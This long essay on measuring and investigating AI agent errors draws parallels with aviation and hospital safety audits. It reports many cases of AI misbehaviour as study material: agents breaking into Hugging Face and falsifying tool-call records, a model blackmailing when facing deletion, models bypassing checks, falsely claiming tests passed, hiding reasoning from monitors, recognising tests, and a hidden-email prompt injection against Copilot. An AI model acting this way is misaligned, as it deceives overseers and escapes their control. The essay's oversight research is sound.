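The sample contains 21 errors in 100 runs, but the weighted error rate is 5.8 percent. The single error in the ordinary group contributes almost a third of the estimate, so reading more ordinary runs would be wise. Weighting works only if every run had a known chance of selection. If people read none of the runs that the alert didn't flag, weighting cannot correct for the omission.

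The FAA advises airlines to match the number of observations on each fleet to its share of departures, which makes the sample roughly self-weighting. But it also advises a minimum of 50 observations even for a small fleet, and it allows a LOSA to concentrate on airports or routes with known problems. An airline that does either will observe too many flights of one kind, and must give those flights less weight when it calculates a rate for the whole airline.

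Zhang and colleagues' test conversations had a similar imbalance because they deliberately included many difficult orders, such as complicated diets and cancellations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality gate would probably miss a smaller share of defects in ordinary traffic. The company could correct for the imbalance if it knew how often real customers placed each kind of order.

### Errors that both methods miss

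If two methods cover the same work, their overlap can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. This is called capture-recapture, after a way of counting wild animals. Suppose that staff report 40 errors, observers find 100, and 10 errors appear on both lists. The observers found 10 of the 40 reported errors, or a quarter. If they also found a quarter of all errors, there must be 400 in total:

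total = 40 × 100 ÷ 10 = 400

The two methods together found 130 different errors (40 + 100 − 10), so neither saw the other 270.

The estimate depends heavily on the 10 shared errors. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which compares two sources of infection data, uses Chapman's version of the formula, which is less biased in small samples. With the invented numbers, Chapman's version gives about 375 errors, with a 95 percent range of about 200 to 550.

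The method also assumes that an error's chance of appearing on one list doesn't depend on whether it is on the other. George Pólya applied the same formula to two proofreaders in 1975. In *Cardinalities in proofreading*, Klazar (2025) proves that the estimate is usually close if the text has many errors and the proofreaders detect them independently.

This assumption fails if staff and observers share a blind spot. Suppose neither group could notice another 200 errors, perhaps because nobody present knew the correct procedure. The two lists would still contain 40 and 100 errors, with 10 on both, so the estimate would still be 400, but the true total would be 600. The estimate is also too low if some errors are easier for everyone to see, because those errors appear on both lists and inflate the overlap.

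Methods that are good at finding different errors cause the opposite problem. In the hospital study described earlier, chart review and the computer search found few of the same adverse drug events, so the formula would give about 1,440 events (398 × 275 ÷ 76). That estimate could well be too high if the program was good at finding events that chart reviewers tend to overlook.

*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* (Rolland, Garnier et al., 2021) used capture-recapture to estimate the number of cases at a French university hospital. A search of hospital records found 460 cases, staff had reported 67, and 59 were on both lists. The estimated total was 521, implying that 53 cases were on neither list. However, the reported cases were more severe than the others. If severe cases were also more likely to have the right diagnosis code in the records, the two sources were not independent and the true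 total was higher. *Hospital databases for the identification of adverse drug reactions* (2021), a study of nine other French hospitals, used a third data source to check for such dependence.

Counting the overlap also requires recognising the same case on both lists. Rolland and colleagues could do this because the drug safety centre kept the medical records behind its anonymous reports. An airline could not reliably match a pilot's report with an anonymous LOSA form. Anonymity therefore makes the overlap very difficult to count, while a confidential system could let a trusted outside body match the cases.

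Two language models are a poor pair for capture-recapture if they overlook the same things. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of decisions, from people and from language models, about which papers belonged in a review. Of 316 papers that belonged, seven were selected in only one set, each time one made by people. This is only one review, and its design could not count papers that everybody missed, but the result suggests pairing an automated reviewer with a person instead of a second model.

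### Agreement between observers

These calculations assume that human judgement is correct, so it matters whether two people would record the same errors. Percentage agreement is misleading when errors are rare. If two observers each flagged 1 percent of transcripts at random, they would agree on about 98 percent of them, almost always because neither had flagged an error.

Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

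kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues had two people label 80 of the coffee agent's conversations without seeing the automated verdicts. One flagged 15 conversations, the other flagged 9, and 8 were on both lists, so they agreed on 72 of the 80, or 90 percent. Chance alone would have produced 74 percent agreement, because both passed most conversations. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74), or about 0.61. With so few defects, the 95 percent range is wide, from 0.33 to 0.83.

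Hospital reviewers do about as well. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a review of studies in which people searching patient records for signs of harm agreed 83 to 94 percent of the time, with an average kappa of 0.65.

Kappa measures consistency, not accuracy, so two observers who learned the same wrong rule could score 1. It also doesn't show how many errors both missed. The capture-recapture formula gives about 17 defective conversations for the coffee agent (15 × 9 ÷ 8), only one more than the two people found between them. But both read the same transcripts using the same definitions, so they probably missed some of the same errors.

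Observers should also work independently. In the study of product recommendations, the form for human labellers displayed the automated judge's verdict, which may have biased them towards it, as noted in the paper. Showing the verdict tends to inflate measured agreement and the judge's apparent sensitivity and specificity.

### Many runs of one model

Observing 30,000 runs of one AI model is more like observing one crew that operates every flight than observing 30,000 flights by different crews. One crew's bad habit affects only the flights it operates, and the FAA advises observing as many different crews as possible. But if a model misreads a certain kind of instruction, it may do so every time that instruction appears, for every customer.

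Suppose a company tests a model on 300 tasks, runs each one 100 times, and finds no errors in the 30,000 runs. If the runs are independent, the 3 ÷ n rule gives an upper bound of 0.01 percent. If every run of a task has the same result, the company has made only 300 observations, and the bound is 3 ÷ 300, or 1 percent. Most models vary somewhat between runs, so the appropriate bound would usually be between the two.

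Sampling at random from real traffic avoids much of this problem. If the company draws 30,000 transcripts at random from last month's traffic and finds no errors, the bound of 0.01 percent holds for last month, even though one model produced them all. It may not hold for next month, because a new customer, tool or software update could trigger the same error in thousands of runs at once. Airline crews are not entirely independent either, since a badly designed callout procedure can lead half of them into the same error, but an airline rarely replaces all its pilots at the same time.

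Several studies of language models as reviewers allow for such dependence. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted 145 errors in manuscripts and grouped the results by error, because repeated attempts to find the same error are not independent. The study of peer review comments compared 65,704 pairs of comments from only 82 papers, so it calculated its margins of error by drawing whole papers at random 10,000 times and recording how much the result varied. Fiedler likewise recommends resampling whatever unit the study was designed around. For a deployed agent, that unit might be the customer or the type of task.

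An automated reviewer's mistakes can also come in clusters. Suppose one new customer of the invented company with 100,000 transcripts works in an unusual but harmless way, which adds 100 false alarms. The flagged total rises from 1,089 to 1,189, and the corrected estimate more than doubles, from 100 errors to 212, though the number of real errors hasn't changed.

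## What replaces the interview for an AI system?

Counting errors doesn't explain why they happen. In aviation, the usual way to find out is to ask the person who made the error. In *Aviation Safety Reporting System*, Hooey (2021) describes the NASA programme she directed as concerned with "WHY" and not "WHO". Two experts screen every report within three days, and the form has a space for telephone numbers so that analysts can call for further details. Charles Billings, one of the programme's founders, valued incident reports for the insights in people's narratives, not for the number of events.

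An accident from before the programme existed illustrates his point. In December 1974, the pilots of TWA Flight 514 and their controller misunderstood each other, and the aircraft hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had the same misunderstanding and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, which had no system for passing the warning to other airlines. A record of the United flight's altitude would have shown the aircraft was too low, but only the pilots could explain what they thought the controller had meant.

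An interview can reveal what a person noticed, what they were trying to do and why it seemed sensible. The first officer who did the descent checklist from memory may not have known that the airline forbade it, or may have wanted to save time while the radio was busy, and the LOSA form could look the same in both cases. Training could fix the first problem, but the second might need a shorter checklist.

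People also misremember, and someone worried about their job may leave things out. NASA partly compensates by matching reports from different people about the same event. But an investigator can at least assume that the pilot was there and remembers some of what happened, while both are uncertain for an AI model.

### Asking the model

A model questioned in a new session normally has no memory of the run and can only read the transcript. It will usually give fluent answers to the questions a person would be asked in an interview. Those answers may be good guesses, but they aren't first-hand accounts, much as another pilot with the same training could only infer from a cockpit recording why the crew acted as they did.

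Continuing the original session may be better, because the model then processes the same text again and might have some access to its earlier state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, tested for such access. Lindsey recorded the pattern of internal activity that an idea produces in a Claude model, inserted that pattern while the model was doing something unrelated, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the idea about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, it never claimed to notice an injected thought.

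Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an accident interview. He put an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If he also inserted the pattern for that word into the model's earlier activity, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. The answer therefore depended partly on the model's internal state, which is mildly encouraging, but the experimenter could plant an intention that the model then claimed as its own. An investigator would need other evidence before relying on such self-reports.

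Visible reasoning has one advantage over a later answer because the model writes it before acting. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, tested whether this reasoning includes the real influences on a model's answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so complete reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

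In another of their tests, models learned during training to exploit faults in six artificial tasks that rewarded wrong answers. The models used the faults on more than 99 percent of questions, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

These models are old, and a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. An agent working through hundreds of steps probably has to write out more of its plans to keep track of them, so its written reasoning may be more informative than these percentages suggest. Even so, if the reasoning doesn't mention something, an investigator can't conclude that it had no influence.

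Direct questions are still worth asking. In an experiment by Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered research it objected to and disclosed this only when asked directly. Developers can also train models to admit errors, but someone would have to check the admissions against a record.

### What has to be kept

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what that record should contain. They look for causes in the system itself, such as its training data, and in its circumstances, such as an unclear request or a broken tool. They also look for "cognitive errors", in which the agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out its choice wrongly. An interviewer would ask a pilot about similar errors. Ezell and colleagues use the term only for visible faults in behaviour, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind.

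The table lists some of the records they recommend and what each could help to establish.

| Record | What it could help to establish |
|---|---|
| Instructions and outside material that the agent received | Whether the request was unclear or a web page contained hostile instructions |
| Visible reasoning | Whether the agent wrote down a false assumption |
| Actions and tool responses | What the agent did and what came back |
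| Logs from the software around the model | Whether an error message ever reached the model |
| Exact model version and settings | Whether a rerun uses the same system |
| Change log | Whether a recent update introduced the problem |
| State of each tool before, during and after use | What was in a shopping basket when the agent paid |

The change log has to be thorough because several harmless-looking changes can cause a problem together. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company's best explanation was that changes that had looked beneficial individually may have caused the problem when combined.

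Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from the public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had recognised them as suspect and followed them anyway. To investigate further, they would need the email, the intermediate prompts and Copilot's reasoning.

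Records also expire. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers arrange for no storage. Anthropic took at least six months to notice the January breach in its own tests. By then, a customer's transcript would normally have been deleted.

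Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where errors are more likely or could do more damage, such as when an agent can spend a user's money. This seems a sensible compromise, because keeping everything would be expensive and expose a lot of private material. It would not help with errors in work that nobody had considered risky.

### Running it again

With a good enough record, an investigator can put the same agent back into the same situation and change one thing, which is impossible with a pilot. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating models' motives, uses such reruns to distinguish mistakes from misalignment. A model that makes a mistake causes harm without realising it, while a misaligned model, as the essay defines it, knowingly goes against the user's intent. A simple block on destructive commands may stop a confused model, but one deliberately evading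 its overseers may find a way round the block.

In some tests, for example, a model facing deletion can blackmail somebody. The instructions included a line telling the model to analyse its situation and what this meant for its ability to continue pursuing its goals. When Hopman and colleagues removed that line, the essay reports, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86 to 18 percent. An apparently harmless instruction therefore accounted for most of the blackmail, which someone reading one of the original transcripts might have blamed on a drive for self-preservation. The remaining rate of 18 percent still needs explaining.

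The essay also describes an investigation of laziness in the model Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi had to add an automatic check to some software and then save a file to the project. The software already contained many errors, so the check blocked the save. In 13 percent of runs, Kimi bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, violating its instructions. In its reasoning, it often remarked that fixing them would be a lot of work.

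The researchers treated those remarks as a hypothesis. When they reduced the number of errors, Kimi evaded the check less often, as one would expect if it was avoiding work. When they described the situation in the third person and asked what should be done, Kimi never recommended leaving the errors, so it probably hadn't misunderstood the task. They also let Kimi choose how widely someone would review its work, and it was no more likely to choose a narrow review after evading the check.

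They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They are rightly cautious about the second finding, because Kimi may have recognised the test or failed to see that a narrow review would help it.

The essay lists ten worrying cases in which further investigation suggested a more innocent explanation. The list was meant to make that point, so it can't be used to estimate how often worrying behaviour is innocent. The evidence in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from UK AISI, the government institute that disclosed the Mythos 5 incident, is more mixed. In a large study, stronger incentives led to more unsanctioned behaviour on average, which is hard to explain by confusion alone. But clarifying or changing the instructions mattered about as much. The institute thinks earlier one-off cases were partly genuine misalignment.

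A faithful rerun needs at least the full transcript and a copy of the files as they were during the original run. Even then, a website the agent visited may have changed, and nobody should rerun an attack on a real website. A language model can imitate the original website, but the agent may notice that something is artificial and behave differently.

### Forty reruns of a false claim

Suppose a company's coding agent fixes a bug and reports that all the tests passed, but the log shows that it never ran them. When an employee asks why it said so, the agent replies that it relied on a test report already in the folder. That report exists, but it is from the previous week. The agent may have mistaken it for a current one, or it may claim success after every job and have used the report as an excuse only when questioned.

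The company restores the files and messages to the point just after the repair and runs the same version of the model from there 20 times. It then deletes the old report, changes nothing else, and runs the model 20 more times. If the agent claims success whatever it finds, deleting the report should make little difference. The invented results are:

| Condition | Reruns | False claims that tests passed |
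|---|---|---|
| Old report present | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| Old report deleted | 20 | 3 (15%) |

The old report clearly had an effect. If it had none, a difference at least this large would occur in only about one in 1,000 such experiments. The fall of 55 percentage points is imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly 30 to 80 points.

The report may not explain every false claim. If deleting it never causes a false claim, the report was necessary for about four-fifths (55 ÷ 70) of the false claims made when it was there. The original error was therefore probably one of those, but nobody can be certain about a single run. The company should clear out old reports before each job. Because that would not prevent the other 15 percent, it should also automatically compare claims about tests with the log.

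The result doesn't show whether the agent mistook the old report for a current one. It may have known the report was old and used it to make the claim look supported. The company could put "last week's results" in large letters at the top of the report and run the agent again. If the false claims continued at the same rate, confusion about the date would be an unlikely explanation.

Twenty reruns per condition won't always be enough. With 14 false claims in one group and 12 in the other, the plausible change in the rate of false claims would range from a fall of 39 percentage points to a rise of 19, and the company would have learned little. Rare errors are even harder to study, because 20 reruns would probably not produce any.

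### Looking inside the model

Reruns show which conditions change a model's behaviour, but not how. To investigate how, researchers can examine the model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text. They try to find patterns that correspond to an idea, such as "this is a simulation", and check whether those patterns are active when the model acts.

Anthropic did this when it revised its explanation of the four breaches. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the company also resampled the transcripts (had the model continue from points in the original runs) and probed the models outside their original context. This work led Anthropic to add recklessness to an explanation that had relied on the models' own statements. Anthropic had seen similar faults before, including Claude Fable 5 making excuses for price-fixing, so the new explanation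 is more believable than if it rested on the four incidents alone.

Studying activations requires access to the model's internals, which for most leading models only the developer has. A pattern in the activations can also be present without causing the action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that one part of a model might drive an action while another part represents disapproval of it. An investigator who found the disapproval could easily misjudge why the model acted. A better test is to weaken the suspected pattern and run the model again, much like deleting the old test report. But according to the essay, researchers have mostly developed these methods on single steps or short pieces of reasoning, not on long agent runs.

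### Asking the people around it

People still have to answer some questions, such as what the user meant by an unclear request. Ezell and colleagues note that users may also know which permissions and accounts they gave an agent. If the agent was using a browser, the log might not show that the user had accepted a data policy in an earlier session.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2021) proposes that social robots, such as those that help older people at home, should carry a data recorder like an aircraft's. Investigators would compare its record of what the robot sensed and did with accounts from the injured person and other witnesses. If someone fell and the robot didn't call for help, the recorder might show that its camera didn't capture the fall, and a neighbour might remember a chair in front of the camera.

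Their project tests the process on mock accidents, with volunteers as witnesses and investigators. This is a good way to practise, because the organisers know what happened and can check whether the investigators work it out. But the volunteers haven't been hurt and can't lose their jobs, so they are probably easier to interview than real witnesses. The person who put the chair there, or the engineer who gave an agent too many permissions, would need some protection before speaking freely.

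### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tried to establish why about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They couldn't question or rerun most of the agents, because about 95 percent were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the model either. Deactivating and encrypting the model was a reasonable way to contain it, but it ruled out the most informative experiments.

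METR had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' visible reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Most of the transcripts were far too long to read, so METR relied heavily on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse them. For one analysis, it took 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and tagged the reasons that appeared in their reasoning, allowing more than one per agent.

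| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the automated scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the system they had been told to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 percent of the agents were mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30 percent in solutions or earlier runs. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to separate. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful.

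The reasoning also revealed a false belief that would be hard to infer from the agents' actions alone. The agents thought the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them if they had obtained the answer improperly. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented this check, so the agents put enormous effort into fooling a reviewer that didn't exist. Investigators hope to learn about mistaken beliefs like this from a pilot, such as the misunderstanding before the TWA crash.

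Many agents also had tasks that were impossible by accident. The test's designers estimate that this was true of 30 to 40 percent of the target programs. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found similar admissions in a small sample of transcripts, so those agents probably weren't making an innocent mistake. But the impossible tasks also contributed, and they are easier to fix than the agents' willingness to break in.

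METR interviewed nine OpenAI researchers about the agents' behaviour and how the company had assembled the data. One mentioned that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why some agents accepted assignments from strangers. A transcript of the attack could easily lack this background. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover investigating it.

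The table of motives is uncertain because METR didn't have time to inspect the tags carefully, and its AI analysts had made serious mistakes elsewhere. One missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case its summary didn't make clear that an agent had been deceptive. About 5 percent of the agents involved were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but couldn't rule them out.

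Most of the transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity, and in about 7 percent the agents had falsified some of the recorded tool calls. The falsifications that METR found were obvious, small-scale tests, but more skilful ones would be harder to detect. The agents seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, so in this case it may be more reliable than the record of their actions. It could still be incomplete, as it was in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The 21 agents tagged as wanting to help others were those that mentioned this motive in their reasoning, but it may have influenced more agents.

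OpenAI didn't pay METR, but it provided roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits and could remove non-public information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that it wanted to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

According to The Decoder, METR wants later investigations to also examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. To find out whether the model in the Hugging Face breach would have done worse things, investigators would probably have to run the deactivated model again, on computers not connected to anything it could damage.

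## Do watching and penalties cause errors to be hidden?

Rerunning a model shows what else it might have done only if it behaves in the test as it did in the original incident. LOSA's designers had a similar worry about pilots, who might work more carefully than usual when watched and hide their errors if they expected punishment. Language models can change in comparable ways, though for different reasons. Many can recognise a test, and training can favour errors that reviewers don't see.

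### Pilots and nurses under observation

Pilots who distrust an audit may put on the "angel" performance the FAA warns about, which makes the airline's flying look better than it ordinarily is. Klinect and colleagues attribute much of this mistrust to doubts about LOSA's purpose, especially at airlines running their first audit. They suggest checking for this before the audit starts by asking random pilots in the crew room whether they have heard of LOSA and what it is for.

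Klinect and colleagues also advise suspending an audit immediately if many crews refuse, though they don't say how many. One problem is that the remaining crews may not be typical. Suppose observers ask 200 crews and 60 refuse. The other 140 crews fly 7 unstable approaches, a rate of 5 percent. If the 60 would have flown another 9, the rate for all 200 would be 8 percent, but nobody could work that out from the observers' forms.

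The refusals also give reason to doubt the observations of crews who accept. If nearly a third of crews distrust the audit enough to refuse, some of the others have probably agreed reluctantly and are flying differently because they are being watched. More observations would not fix this, because they would only measure the same unusual behaviour more precisely.

Pilots clearly don't hide everything. Observers in the LOSA archive recorded what they took to be deliberate rule-breaking on 49 percent of flights, which would be surprising if most crews were being unusually careful because they were watched. The true figure may be higher, since deliberate shortcuts are the easiest errors to avoid for one flight. Trust can also change between audits. According to Klinect and colleagues, pilots resist less once they have seen the results and the airline's plans. A second audit may therefore record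 more errors because the pilots are more relaxed, which would hide some of the real improvement.

Nurses might react to an observer in the same way. Some studies try to prevent this by disguising the observation, so that staff usually know someone is present but not that the person is counting their errors. Only two of the 23 studies of intravenous drugs that Rajakumar and colleagues reviewed used disguised observation. Comparing those two with the others would reveal little about the observer effect, because the studies also differ in wards, drugs and definitions of an error.

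Nurses still make errors when they know they are being observed. In Sydney, nurses made at least one error in 27 percent of the doses they gave in front of an observer. The observers also recorded procedural failures, such as not checking a patient's identification, which a nurse trying to impress them would presumably have avoided. The error rate without an observer could still be higher, or it could be lower if the observers made nurses nervous.

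A better test would use a record that exists whether or not anyone is watching. For example, an airline could compare flight data from observed and unobserved flights. This would require a list of the observed flights. LOSA forms deliberately omit the details that identify them, so a trusted outside body would have to hold the list and release only averages.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that someone is testing it. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that it grew while OpenAI was training o3, an earlier reasoning model. The researchers used alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Some tempt the model to cheat, falsify a log or underperform on purpose. Over one stretch of training, the share of runs in which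 o3's visible reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent.

OpenAI meant this stretch of training to improve o3's abilities and did not include alignment tests in it, so the awareness was a by-product. o3 also wrote more about graders and oversight in general, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call "metagaming". The increase occurred even in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it. They suggest instead that working out how a task is graded helps a model score well on many kinds of task. Remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment" also influenced how often o3 misbehaved.

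Newer models seem to mention tests more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, showed awareness of being tested in 41.1 percent of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6 percent. These percentages aren't directly comparable with o3's because the tests were different.

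In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not regard such low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra had recognised too many of the tests and Apollo had only three days to run them. An airline should be similarly cautious about excellent audit results if the crews distrusted the observers.

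Counting how often models write that they are being tested probably underestimates how often they recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that models without visible reasoning mention tests less than 1 percent of the time. It therefore directly asked 12 models to distinguish tests from real use. They scored above 0.75 on AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six open-weight models also distinguished the two, with a score above 0.7. These results show that the models could behave differently in tests, but not whether they do.

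A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. It may be careless if it thinks nothing is real, as in the Anthropic breach, where the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When UK AISI tested Astra on simulated hacking tasks, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake and sometimes attacked out-of-bounds targets. AISI doesn't yet know how much this suspicion contributed to the attacks. Observing pilots mostly makes audit results look better than normal performance, but testing a model can make its behaviour look either better or worse than usual.

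### Tests made from real conversations

One solution is to build tests mostly from ordinary use, so that they look like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a real ChatGPT conversation, automatically removes information that could identify the user, and cuts it off after one of the user's messages. An unreleased model writes the next reply, and automated graders check it for 20 kinds of misconduct.

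To find out whether models could recognise these tests, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write replies in several settings. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 then read the transcripts and judged whether each came from a test. An automated reviewer also checked whether the original reasoning had mentioned an alignment test.

| Setting | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
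| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Tests built from real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% |
| A public coding test | 100% | 0% |

For ChatGPT conversations, the method almost eliminated the difference. The copies of GPT-5.2 suspected that real conversations were tests about as often as simulated ones, usually because a user was trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. They recognised traditional tests largely from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

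The simulated conversations also predicted real behaviour fairly well. When a type of misconduct became at least 1.5 times more or less common, they predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But they badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. This happened about 21 times as often in real use as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

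This is a bigger problem for agents, whose next step may depend on files or websites that have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased agent use live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original transcript and a copy of the code. In an experiment with Codex, the company's coding agent, a judge shown one real and one simulated run misidentified the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

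The method was less successful with Astra. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its own employees had given to Codex, and Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of them, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76 percent in the original runs. The original runs came from several models, so part of the gap between them and Astra may come from differences between models. Even so, real tasks alone are evidently not enough to make a simulation convincing.

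These tests can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million would have only about a 10 percent chance of including it.

Reading transcripts of real use doesn't require a convincing simulation. It happens after the work is finished and leaves no trace in the conversation. A model can still write about oversight during real work, but this seems to be rare. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01 percent of a sample of internal Codex conversations and 0.03 percent of ChatGPT replies. They worry that a model could guess when nobody keeps a log, for instance when a customer has strict rules on storing data, and behave worse there.

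### What a penalty can teach

After finding an error, a developer usually wants to train the model not to repeat it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If an automated reviewer's flags lower the score, the model can score higher by making fewer errors or by making errors that the reviewer misses. Training rewards both equally, because the penalty depends only on what the reviewer flags.

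A model may happen to leave its doubts out of its reasoning on one attempt, score better, and become more likely to leave them out next time. This can happen without the model being afraid or having a plan, whereas a nurse who hides an error has usually decided to.

Ignoring false alarms, the number of flags is the number of errors multiplied by the share that the reviewer catches. In this invented example, flags fall by three-quarters after training, either because there are fewer errors or because the reviewer catches a smaller share of them.

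| 1,000 tasks | Errors | Share caught | Flags | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| After training, with better conduct | 25 | 80% | 20 | 5 |
| After training, with better concealment | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |

A company that only counted flags couldn't tell the last two rows apart. To distinguish them, people could read 100 random tasks that the reviewer had passed. They would expect to find about eight errors if the model had learned to conceal them, and probably none or one if it had improved. They would have to judge the model by what it did, because its reasoning might be what had changed. The company would also have to keep their findings out of training, or the model could learn to hide errors from these readers too.

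In experiments, models penalised for expressing bad intentions in their visible reasoning have sometimes learned to stop writing about them while continuing to misbehave. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against signals inside a model could have the same effect.

o3's later training is a real example of the ambiguity. In a test that tempted the model to falsify a log, it misbehaved in 95.2 percent of runs at a late stage of its capabilities training, but in only 0.7 percent after OpenAI had finished training it. Reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may still have been responding to the grader without mentioning it. OpenAI's researchers could not yet distinguish these explanations.

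### Rewarding a confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) proposes separating a model's report on its work from the work itself. After answering, the model receives a further instruction to write a confession. In it, the model lists everything the answer should have achieved, assesses whether it did, and mentions anything unclear. One grader scores the answer as usual, and another scores only the honesty of the confession. Admitting to cheating can raise the confession's score and never lowers the answer's score.

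Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare confessions to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained by cheating. They also explain why a model that can fool the task grader might not fool the confession grader. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming task honestly and a 50 percent chance of tricking the task grader, so cheating gives the better score. Denying it in the confession might also work half the time, but a model that has cheated can point to the line of code where it cheated. If the confession grader accepts that evidence more than half the time, the model scores better by confessing honestly.

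OpenAI tested this with a writing task that specified the number of words in each sentence. The grader was bad at counting, so the model learned to put the required number in brackets after each sentence, regardless of its actual length. The grader became worse at detecting failures as training went on. An equally weak grader scored the model's confessions, yet the model eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

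Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, OpenAI reported a 4.4 percent probability that the model disobeyed and then failed to confess. As worded, this is a share of all runs, not just those in which the model disobeyed, so it doesn't show how likely a particular error is to go unreported. If the model disobeyed in half the runs, it failed to confess in about 9 percent of those, but if it disobeyed in a fifth, the share rises to 22 percent.

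Most of the missed confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. Confessions, like hospital incident reports, might therefore miss many unnoticed errors.

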